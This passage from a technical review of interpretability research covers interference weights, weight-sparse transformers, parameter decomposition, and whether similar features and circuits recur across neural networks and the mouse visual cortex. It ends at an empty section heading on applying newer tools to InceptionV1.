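Researchers could read InceptionV1's weights because they knew what the neurons at both ends detected, a few large weights seemed to have most of the effect, and each weight was the same for every photograph. The connections in attribution graphs, by contrast, vary with the prompt. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders now produce features that people can often name, so researchers have gone back to the fixed weights to see whether they can read the connections between those features.

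### Weights between learned features

If an early feature writes the direction $w$ into the residual stream and a later feature reads along $r$, the weight between them is $r \cdot w$, as it was for neurons. This weight doesn't depend on the text. These weights are hard to read directly because features in superposition overlap, and every overlap produces a weight.

Two random directions of length 1 in a space of $d$ dimensions have a dot product that averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. If a later feature reads exactly along the direction of one early feature, the real connection between them has a weight of 1. A weight of 0.1 is 3.2 standard deviations from zero, and a random direction has a 0.16% chance of a weight at least that large, positive or negative. In a dictionary of a million features, about 1,600 unrelated features would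 have weights above 0.1 in size to the same later feature. A real connection with a weight of 0.05 would be hidden among some 114,000 accidental ones at least as large. Trained directions are not random, but a million of them cannot fit into 1,000 dimensions without overlapping.

These accidental connections are called interference weights. A model can tolerate most of them because the features they connect rarely occur together, but the weights alone don't show which connections ever make a difference. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, write that avoiding this problem was the main reason for studying attribution graphs, which include only the features active on one prompt.

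"A Toy Model of Interference Weights" treats the toy model of superposition as a very simple circuit that should pass every feature through unchanged. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to every other feature. In the pentagon arrangement, where five features share two dimensions, all the nonzero weights between different features are therefore interference weights.

Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their one-layer language model.

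This comparison makes the problem look easier than it is, because the large weights were mostly real. In a second toy network, which approximated a less regular circuit, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. A more principled test is to remove a weight and see whether the network's errors increase. But a dictionary of 30 million features has 900 trillion pairs to test, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers may eventually need billions of features. They therefore tried measures that need less computation, such as multiplying each weight by how much the two features are active together. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shown at a lab meeting.

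### Interference in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) ran the computationally demanding test on a real language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP layer and wrote out every connection among tokens, positions, features and output scores. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters.

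To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output scores raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. "E" still gets the highest total score because the direct path, the attention heads and the MLP layer all give it a fairly high score, although none of them ranks it first.

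Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions, which they call its effectiveness. For a sample of weights, they also measured helpfulness, the rise in the model's loss when they removed the weight. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place. The largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text already pointed to the bytes that encode Chinese characters, so sorting them was hardly necessary.

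A feature that fires on line breaks shows a less obvious way that reading weights can mislead. The weights that matter are negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, which keep the feature silent everywhere except at line breaks. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks position, but the attention heads carry an almost exactly opposite signal about position, and the two nearly cancel.

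Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% is still 50 million weights, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Cutting the weights to roughly the number of original parameters made the predictions much worse. The researchers estimate that about 8 million weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness if the effects of removing weights add up, which they may not.

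So even a one-layer model with fairly good units at both ends fails the condition that a few weights should account for most of the computation. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference weights is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading global circuits, and suspect that researchers need a better set of units. For example, if the model sorts tokens by language or part of speech, one connection between categories could replace thousands between tokens.

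### Attention weights between features

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had no way to extract features, so they described attention heads with tables of tokens and summarized the tables by their eigenvalues. In Anthropic's July 2025 update, Olah restates the same circuits in terms of features. If $w_s$, $w_q$ and $w_k$ are the directions that features $s$, $q$ and $k$ write and $r_t$ is the direction that feature $t$ reads, a head's fixed weights between them are

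$$\text{OV: } r_t^{T}\, W_{OV}\, w_s \qquad\qquad \text{QK: } w_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, w_k$$

The OV weight is the effect of feature $s$ at the attended position on feature $t$ at the current position. The QK weight is how much a pair of features adds to the attention score.

Olah expects a copying head to turn a feature X into a "say X" feature, which makes the model output X. Induction heads work as before, except that their QK weights match features instead of tokens. They could also match longer patterns by pairing a "the previous token was Y" feature on the current token with a "Y was two tokens back" feature on an earlier one.

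This explains why the 2021 eigenvalue test worked. In small models, the token embeddings approximate the simplest input features, and the unembeddings approximate the "say" features. A head that maps each X to its own "say X" has large diagonal entries in that table, which tends to give positive eigenvalues.

The note contains no measurements. The QK formula also has the same interference problem as the others, and it involves more pairs because each head has its own table. The QK tables account for about 105 million of the 331 million weights in Turner and colleagues' one-layer model.

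### Using weights between features as hints

Researchers can still use a ranked list of connections without reading a whole circuit from it. In Anthropic's May 2026 update, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both fire on text about the colour green and promote the word "green". Suppressing one made the model answer "Red" when asked for the colour of grass, while suppressing the other changed nothing.

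For each feature, they ranked the later features it connects to, weighting the connections by how the features are active together. For the feature that had shown no effect, this ranking turned up features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-digit codes that web pages use. When they asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

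Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.457 from the texts that activate each feature and 0.381 when it also saw the later features. Adding the words each feature promotes brought the score to 0.355. The gain is modest and comes from only ten groups. They also used the method on Claude Haiku 4.5, so connections between features are already useful in models that people use, at least as hints about where to look.

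### Transformers trained to have few weights

Researchers can also train a new model whose weights are easier to read. An earlier attempt, softmax linear units, changed the activation function. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained the weights instead. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

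Limiting the number of nonzero weights removes the interference weights between the model's own units, because connections the model doesn't use usually have a weight of exactly zero. It also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would fill the matrices with nonzero numbers and break the limit.

The models are small and trained only on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task when they fixed every other unit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

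One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Let $d$ be 1 where a double quote opens a string and $s$ be 1 where a single quote does. In simplified form, two neurons in the first MLP layer compute

$$\text{quote detector} = d + s, \qquad \text{quote type} = d - s$$

A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies its type. The model then writes a double quote if the copied value is positive and a single quote if it is negative. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (such as neurons or single attention channels) and 9 edges (nonzero weights). Its four main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher might have found this circuit without knowing the task.

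Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with two brackets, for a nested list, or one, for a flat list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second compares that average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly write one. Gao and colleagues found this error in the full model, and also in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake on new inputs is a better test of an explanation than a neat diagram. This circuit is less tidy, though, because its main channels and some components left out of the diagram have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network.

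In the post announcing the work, Gao calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent". InceptionV1's weights had the same property, although the transformer's attention patterns still change with the text. The string circuit is the closest thing in a trained language model to the curve circuit, since its units have clear meanings, its connections are few and its weights are fixed. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

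Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, a drawback Gao calls a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable, although a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match frontier models.

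They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activations before each layer. In a test with four-layer models, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quote, changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single quote, and translated this change through the bridge. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code ends in a colon. These results suggest that the ordinary model represents the same properties, but they are weaker evidence that it computes with them in the same way.

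Critics have also questioned whether the circuits describe the sparse models accurately. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the main results and presented evidence that the circuits differ from the models' "true computations". Researchers run this risk whenever they look for the smallest part of a model that can do a task, because that part may use a method the whole model doesn't rely on. Gao and colleagues had already warned that fixing units at their average is an imperfect test.

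Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, described individual weights without choosing tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python test describing those tokens. They then restored the weight only where the test was true. If the description is good, this should recover most of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight only where the test is false should recover little. They checked each description on text that was not used to write it.

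| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same architecture as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

One weight, for instance, matters only on the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine input weights, and different ones handle numbers with one, two or three digits. But most nonzero weights have no reliable description, even in the best model. The Python tests use only nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight that depends on meaning. They also describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

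### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and tries to divide its weights into simple parts, each with one job. Researchers at Apollo Research introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in January 2025, and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition followed that June. The version that reached a complete language model is VPD, which Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed at Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as

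$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent $u_c v_c^T$ reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder, $\Delta$, makes the parts sum exactly to the original weights, and training keeps it small.

A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers down, so that the model needs as few subcomponents as possible. To keep the estimates accurate, VPD scales each subcomponent by a factor between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the output to stay close to the original. It chooses some of these factors at random and searches for others that change the output the most.

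The search matters because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a weaker test would mark both as unnecessary. But removing only one shifts the score by 5, so VPD has to treat both as necessary. The same rule discourages feature splitting. If VPD replaced one real mechanism with a hundred narrow copies, the copies it marked as unnecessary could switch on together and spoil the output. When Braun and colleagues gave VPD more subcomponents, it used about the same number as before, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries kept using more features.

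Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD divided all of its matrices except the embedding and unembedding into about 10,000 working subcomponents, of which about 205 matter for an average token. Keeping only those gave predictions about as good as the original model's when it was 8% to 12% of the way through training. That is a substantial loss, though the measure is demanding. A longer search for damaging combinations also broke the decomposition, with the divergence from the original predictions rising from 0.8 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that a decomposition doesn't need to withstand every possible attack.

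VPD also splits the QK circuit into query and key subcomponents whose interactions can be measured. Each pair has a fixed interaction strength for a given head and distance between tokens. Distance matters because this model encodes position by rotating queries and keys. Plotting strength against distance gives a one-dimensional counterpart of the small pictures of weights in InceptionV1. One pair, in which both subcomponents matter on more than 96% of tokens, interacts most strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, so this behaviour is not confined to one head. Another pair links forms of "to be" with an earlier "it", as in "it is", but sometimes the "it" is an unrelated one in a previous sentence.

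To follow a whole computation, Braun and colleagues still went back to single prompts. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The usual kind of search for small circuits found six subcomponents that predict "her" with a probability of 0.895. They suggest a simple explanation, in which information about "princess" moves forward and a verb makes a pronoun likely. But when the researchers switched on the supposedly irrelevant subcomponents in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that withstood this test better needed 150 subcomponents, and Braun and colleagues did not try to explain all of them. They think many published circuits have the same weakness, because the searches that found those circuits did not include such a test. For a similar prompt about a prince, 95 of the 150 subcomponents reappeared, an encouraging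 sign that circuits can hold for more than one text.

VPD therefore has fixed parts with fairly clear meanings, but the connections between them cannot yet be read as a whole. Some parts have mixed meanings, such as one that responds to both women's names and scientific text. Turner and colleagues point out that multiplying these parts through the residual stream will produce interference weights too.

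Olah and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that the weights of a model may not be a sum of separate mechanisms. Suppose a network has to double two features that share one axis with opposite signs, so that it stores $h = x_1 - x_2$. A single weight of 2 does both jobs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2h) = 2x_1, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-2h) = 2x_2$$

whenever only one feature is present. Two mechanisms, each needing a weight of 2, add up to a weight of 2 rather than 4. In this case a researcher could call the shared weight one component, but this is less natural when features overlap only partly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that a learned decomposition may reflect the pressures of its own training instead of the model's computation. Heimersheim was a co-author of the first parameter decomposition method.

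Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, report that standard VPD did not preserve the model's behaviour well enough for their comparisons. Their method approximates a matrix as the product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$, using little or no text. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with such products, after further training of the nonzero values. They also replaced a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which is several hundred times larger than the model Braun and colleagues decomposed.

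At the same accuracy, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders. However, each of their units reads from and writes to individual coordinates of a dense model's activations. Nothing makes individual coordinates of the residual stream meaningful, so even a circuit with few connections may end in numbers that nobody can interpret.

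## Do the same features and circuits appear in different models?

The InceptionV1 researchers spent months on ten neurons, and that work is more useful if the same neurons appear in other networks. In 2020, Olah and colleagues claimed that similar features and circuits form across networks, which they called universality. This claim could be only partly true. Networks with the same architecture might learn the same features but connect them differently, or they might learn the same circuits too. Networks with different architectures might share both, only the features, or neither.

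The answer also depends on what counts as the same. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) points out that two networks can give the same outputs, follow the same steps, contain the same information, or have individual parts that do the same job. For example, two transformers that sort strings might give identical results using different algorithms.

### Image networks and the mouse brain

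Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also repeatedly seen both in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch. The comparison covers only low-level features and only convolutional networks, though the four differ a good deal in layout.

Matching neurons by what activates them can be misleading. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which would fire on many of the same photographs although they detect different things. They therefore wanted a test to compare weights as well.

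They also suggested testing the claim on brains. Biologists already believed that brains contain curve detectors, so finding those would prove little. If biologists found a feature in brains that was first discovered in an artificial network, that would be much stronger evidence. Some neuroscientists had told the group that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons that come close. Sophia Sanborn, a coauthor, had discussed links with neuroscience with Olah's group in 2020. The researchers recorded neurons in the first cortical area that processes vision while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to generate 20 images per neuron that were as different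 from one another as possible but were each predicted to excite the neuron at least 85% as strongly as its best image. When the researchers showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their best image.

For many neurons, the images had two distinct parts. The neuron responded to any section of a particular texture in one part but required a fixed pattern in the other. In about three quarters of neurons, the texture was finer than the fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues also replaced the bird and the background in photographs of birds with stripes. In the model, 99% of neurons responded most to an image that contained a boundary between bird and background. For 39%, the stripes on either side of that boundary differed only in how fine they were.

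The match with InceptionV1 is good but not exact, because the mouse neurons need a specific pattern on the coarser side, not just any smooth texture. The boundary results also come from the predictive model, which is itself a convolutional network. The study compares what neurons respond to, so it can't show that a mouse computes the response the way InceptionV1 does.

### Single neurons in language models

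Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 medium models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. This is an easy test of whether neurons recur across language models. If neurons don't match here, they are unlikely to match between models that differ more.

For each neuron in one copy, they looked for the neuron in each other copy whose activity had the highest correlation with it over 100 million tokens. With so many candidates, the best match will look fairly good even if it means nothing. They therefore also mixed each layer's neurons with a random matrix, which is roughly a random rotation, and measured the best match among the mixed units. The score for neuron $i$ is the average difference over the other models $m$:

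$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixed unit. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixed units scores 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, but they admit that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

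Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or a little over 1%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, a small model from a different family, and about 4% in GPT-2 small.

The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron with a single meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each respond to a single letter, covering 18 of the 26 letters. Others fire just after a comma, or throughout medical texts. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early. More than 80% of these neurons were still universal at later stages, and removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

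The low percentage does not show that the models learn different features. Suppose two models represent exactly the same features, but model A gives each feature its own neuron, while each neuron in model B responds to an equal mixture of $k$ features. If the features are independent and vary equally, the correlation between a neuron in A and any neuron in B that includes its feature is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

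This is 0.71 for two features and 0.25 for sixteen. Models that represent features in superposition would therefore have few matching neurons even if their features matched perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a model does.

Learned features should match better if this is right. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature had a close counterpart in a second transformer, but they had picked that feature because it was easy to study. A failure to match would also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's October 2025 update mentions earlier work showing that an SAE's starting weights affect which features it learns, so two dictionaries might differ even if the models do not.

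Gurnee and colleagues found more agreement between models in how neurons affect the output. From about halfway through each model, more and more neurons raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years. Near the very end, neurons that lower the scores of such a set become much more common. This pattern was almost the same in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Layers at similar depths therefore seem to do the same kind of work in different models, even though few individual neurons correspond.

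### How widely do induction heads occur?

Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, are the best-supported case of a shared circuit in language models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and removed attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times. Models of every size with more than one layer went through an abrupt change early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

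The change shows up in how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a measure of how well it uses earlier text. Most of this ability appeared during the change, as induction heads formed. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the change came at a different point in training, the ability and the induction heads both appeared at that new point.

Olsson and colleagues also argue that induction heads provide most of a model's ability to learn from its context. Their evidence for this is strong and causal in small models without MLP layers, but only correlational in large ones. The evidence that large models contain induction heads is stronger.

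This result follows partly from defining induction heads by their behaviour, which GPT-2 seems to achieve with different weights. So models converge on the behaviour more reliably than on the weights, which Olah and colleagues wanted to compare.

### Circuits through training and across sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia, a suite of open models whose developers saved 154 snapshots of each one during training. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they looked for the circuits that perform four simple tasks, including choosing "Mary" or "John" as a sentence's indirect object. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they disrupted all the other connections.

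Models of different sizes learned the tasks after about the same amount of text, and the types of attention heads they needed appeared at about the same point in training. But the roles of individual heads changed. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences (such as "Friday" after "Thursday") lost that role just as another head took it over.

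To check whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues split the indirect-object circuit into three steps and measured how much of the possible effect at each step came from the heads that were supposed to carry it out. These shares stayed stable through training, generally above 50% and above 70% for the last step. The shares were also high in larger Pythia models. However, Pythia-160M doesn't use the heads that detect repeated names in the bigger models, and larger models generally had larger circuits.

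The algorithm was therefore more stable than the components that carried it out, which is a weaker form of universality than Olah and colleagues hoped for. A catalogue of circuits would list steps and the kinds of heads that perform them, but researchers would have to find the specific heads again in every model. The study covers only one model family, trained on the same data at every size, and only tasks that small models can do. Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms.

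In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on group operations, a class of mathematical problems that includes adding hours on a clock. The networks all used methods from the same family, but which of those methods a particular network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues cite these results as "mixed evidence" for universality, the hypothesis that different models learn similar features and circuits.

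Clock arithmetic shows how this can happen. One network could represent the hour $x$ as an angle of $30x$ degrees and another as $150x$ degrees. To add 2 and 3, the first network adds 60 and 90 degrees to get 150, its angle for 5. The second adds 300 and 450 degrees to get 750, its angle for 5, which is two full turns plus 30 degrees. Both networks add by rotating, but a unit that responds to angles near 30 degrees detects 1 o'clock in the first and 5 o'clock in the second, so a researcher who compared their features would see little in common.

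### One circuit for several tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) confirmed that GPT-2 Medium solves the indirect-object task with the same types of heads as GPT-2 small. One type of head lowers the scores of all the names in GPT-2 small, but in GPT-2 Medium it attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's score, which helps the model solve the task. Tigges and colleagues saw a similar difference between GPT-2 small and Pythia.

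Merullo and colleagues then gave GPT-2 Medium a seemingly unrelated task, which was to name the colour of one of three objects listed in a text, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 (78%) appeared in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer from a list of candidates. The main difference is that the names circuit steers the copying heads' attention away from wrong candidates, while the colours circuit steers it towards the right one.

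GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The heads that control what the copying heads ignore were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads, and the head that lowers scores, to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

This intervention uses the right answer to identify the wrong colours, so the high accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The more informative result is that the copying heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the circuit from the names task predicts.

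*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results from comparing circuits found on different variants of the same task. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. Overlap in connections did not predict this well, since the median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that worked in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both. So a circuit that looks the same in two models may not do the same thing, even when the measured overlap is high.

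*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of this kind between model families. GPT-2, Pythia and Llama shared about 70% of their connections on modular arithmetic (the clock problem with other numbers) and about 50% to 60% on factual questions. The researchers matched features between models by correlation, and the figures depend on how good those matches are. Shared structure also has a more practical use, which is predicting a large model's circuit from a smaller model's. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports that this often works in tests on two model families and six tasks, although the transfer is only partial.

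### Does the type of attention matter?

All of these language models are transformers, but transformers differ too. In standard attention, each head has its own keys and values, but in grouped-query attention, which saves memory, several heads share one set. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia, which uses the standard version, with Qwen2.5, which uses the grouped one. He removed heads in order of importance until a model had lost 80% of its performance on a task:

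| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts known to all models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention type determines how concentrated a circuit is more reliably than model size does. If so, large models with grouped attention might be easier to study than people assume.

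The comparison has several weaknesses. Removing one shared set of keys and values from Qwen2.5-1.5B affects six of a layer's twelve heads, while removing a head from Pythia-1.4B affects one of sixteen, so the table counts pieces of different sizes. For the name and fact tasks, the most important piece in both Qwen models in the table is in the first layer, and damage there might garble the text for all later layers even if the circuit is elsewhere. Venkatesh's control for the indirect-object task, removing a head from the middle of the model, would not detect this. The paper also gives two figures, one and eight, for how many removals it takes to break factual recall in the smallest Qwen model. Venkatesh concedes that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and that a proper test needs models that differ only in attention.

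*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a conflicting result on how much single heads matter. Interfering with the most influential head changed the answer in 43% to 63% of cases in models with standard attention, but in only 20% with grouped attention. Perhaps the two studies counted different things as a head. The paper also scores the similarity of models' activations from 0 to 1. The score was 0.875 before the layers where models settle on an answer and 0.274 after them. The paper therefore predicts that findings about early processing, such as induction heads, will transfer between models, but that findings about reasoning in late layers mostly won't. However, similar activations can come from different circuits.

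### Language models without attention

Some language models aren't transformers. Mamba, for example, is a state-space model. It processes text one token at a time and updates a hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer looks back at earlier tokens through attention. Hybrids such as Jamba combine the two designs.

In 2024, Junxuan Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer and a Mamba model and found that most features were similar. Mamba also had an induction circuit analogous to the transformer's, except that Mamba wrote the information about a token into its state one position later. This is the most direct evidence that language models with different architectures can learn similar features and at least one similar circuit. Both models learned from text, however, so the result can't show whether an image network and a language model would have anything in common.

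Another similarity is that transformers give the first token of a text far more attention than its content deserves, a pattern known as an attention sink. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this happens because a head's attention must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to attend somewhere. In GPT-2 medium, the median head's output for the first token is 19.4 times smaller than for other tokens, so attending there effectively switches the head off. The researchers also found neurons that increase or reduce a head's attention to the first token.

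Mamba has no attention scores, but *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports a similar pattern, which it calls a state sink, in Mamba-2. A gate that sets how strongly each token affects the hidden state opens disproportionately for the first token and for line breaks. The pattern is easy to detect but hard to trace to particular units, because more than one set of units can account for it. This is a problem for universality generally. If several sets of units in one model explain a behavior equally well, a mismatch between two models may only mean that researchers picked a different set in each.

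### Eyes in text

In Anthropic's October 2025 update, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII art, which forms pictures out of characters, and in SVG, a code that describes a drawing as a list of shapes. They removed all comments that might identify the picture and looked at the SAE features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same feature responded to the eyes in both drawings and to descriptions of eyes in several languages. They found similar features in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

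The eye feature depends on context. An "@" alone does not activate it, but an underscore, a few slashes for the forehead and two "@" signs are enough. In SVG code, a circle activates it only if the code has already described something like a face. When the researchers moved a dog's mouth away from its eyes in the code, the mouth feature responded most to the dog's red collar. In the code for another dog, drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose after them.

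The features also affect what the model draws. Suppressing a "say smile" feature produced a frowning face, and suppressing it less strongly produced a straight mouth.

InceptionV1 also has eye detectors, which it uses to recognize dog heads. Both networks represent eyes, but they probably detect them differently. A convolutional network relies on where the parts are in the picture, while the Claude features depend heavily on the order of the code, which doesn't change how the drawing looks unless shapes overlap. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar did not investigate how these features become active, and they present the results as preliminary.

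### What happened to the vision motifs?

Olah and colleagues thought that motifs, the patterns that recur in many circuits, might eventually matter more than individual circuits. One of their examples was superposition, which has mattered at least as much in language models. Their other motifs have carried over less well, because several depended on images or on the network's layout.

Equivariance, in which rotated neurons have correspondingly rotated weights, depends on a symmetry in the data that text mostly lacks. The single-letter neurons in GPT-2 form a family like the ten curve detectors, but a text doesn't stay meaningful when every A becomes a B. Arithmetic is a more promising place to look, since adding 1 to one of two numbers adds 1 to their sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for particular pairs of last digits could form an equivariant family only if the weights between them shift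 with the digits, as a curve detector's weights rotate with the curve.

**Merging of cases**, the "unioning over cases" of the dog-head circuit, has a closer counterpart in language models, which do something similar with languages. The SoLU models had separate early neurons for the German and the Dutch "die", while features deeper in Claude respond to the same concept in many languages.

In Anthropic's September 2025 update, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the features that are active on English and French versions of the same text. The longer the text, the more features the two versions shared. This might have been an artefact, for example if features that track position in the text made long passages look alike, so they compared first sentences with first sentences and last with last. The translated pairs shared more features at the end of a paragraph than at the start, while unrelated English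 and French sentences showed the opposite trend. They conclude that the model builds up a richer representation of the meaning as it reads. The result shows that the English and French cases merge, but it doesn't show that they merge as in the dog-head circuit, where the two pathways first inhibit each other.

**Branch specialization**, which gathered InceptionV1's curve detectors in one branch of their layer, has a looser counterpart in transformers. Transformers have no such branches, but the heads of an attention layer also work in parallel with their own weights, and many specialize in tasks such as copying names. The heads are less strictly separated because they all write to the same residual stream and, as Jermyn and colleagues suspect, several may share one behaviour. Different depths of a transformer also specialize. In GPT-2, for example, neurons that respond to a single word are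 mostly in the first two layers.

**Weight banding** depended most on the network's architecture. In the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1 and some other image classifiers, the weights form horizontal stripes. In 2021 the Distill group traced these to the step before the final classification, which averages each channel over the whole image and so discards position. The stripes seem to preserve some information about vertical position. GPT-2 and similar models predict the next token from the vector at a single position, without averaging over the text, so there is no reason to expect such stripes in them. The closest equivalent in a transformer is probably the attention sink, another large, regular pattern that seems to come from one design choice, the requirement that a head's attention weights sum to 1.

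## What did the newer tools find when applied to InceptionV1?

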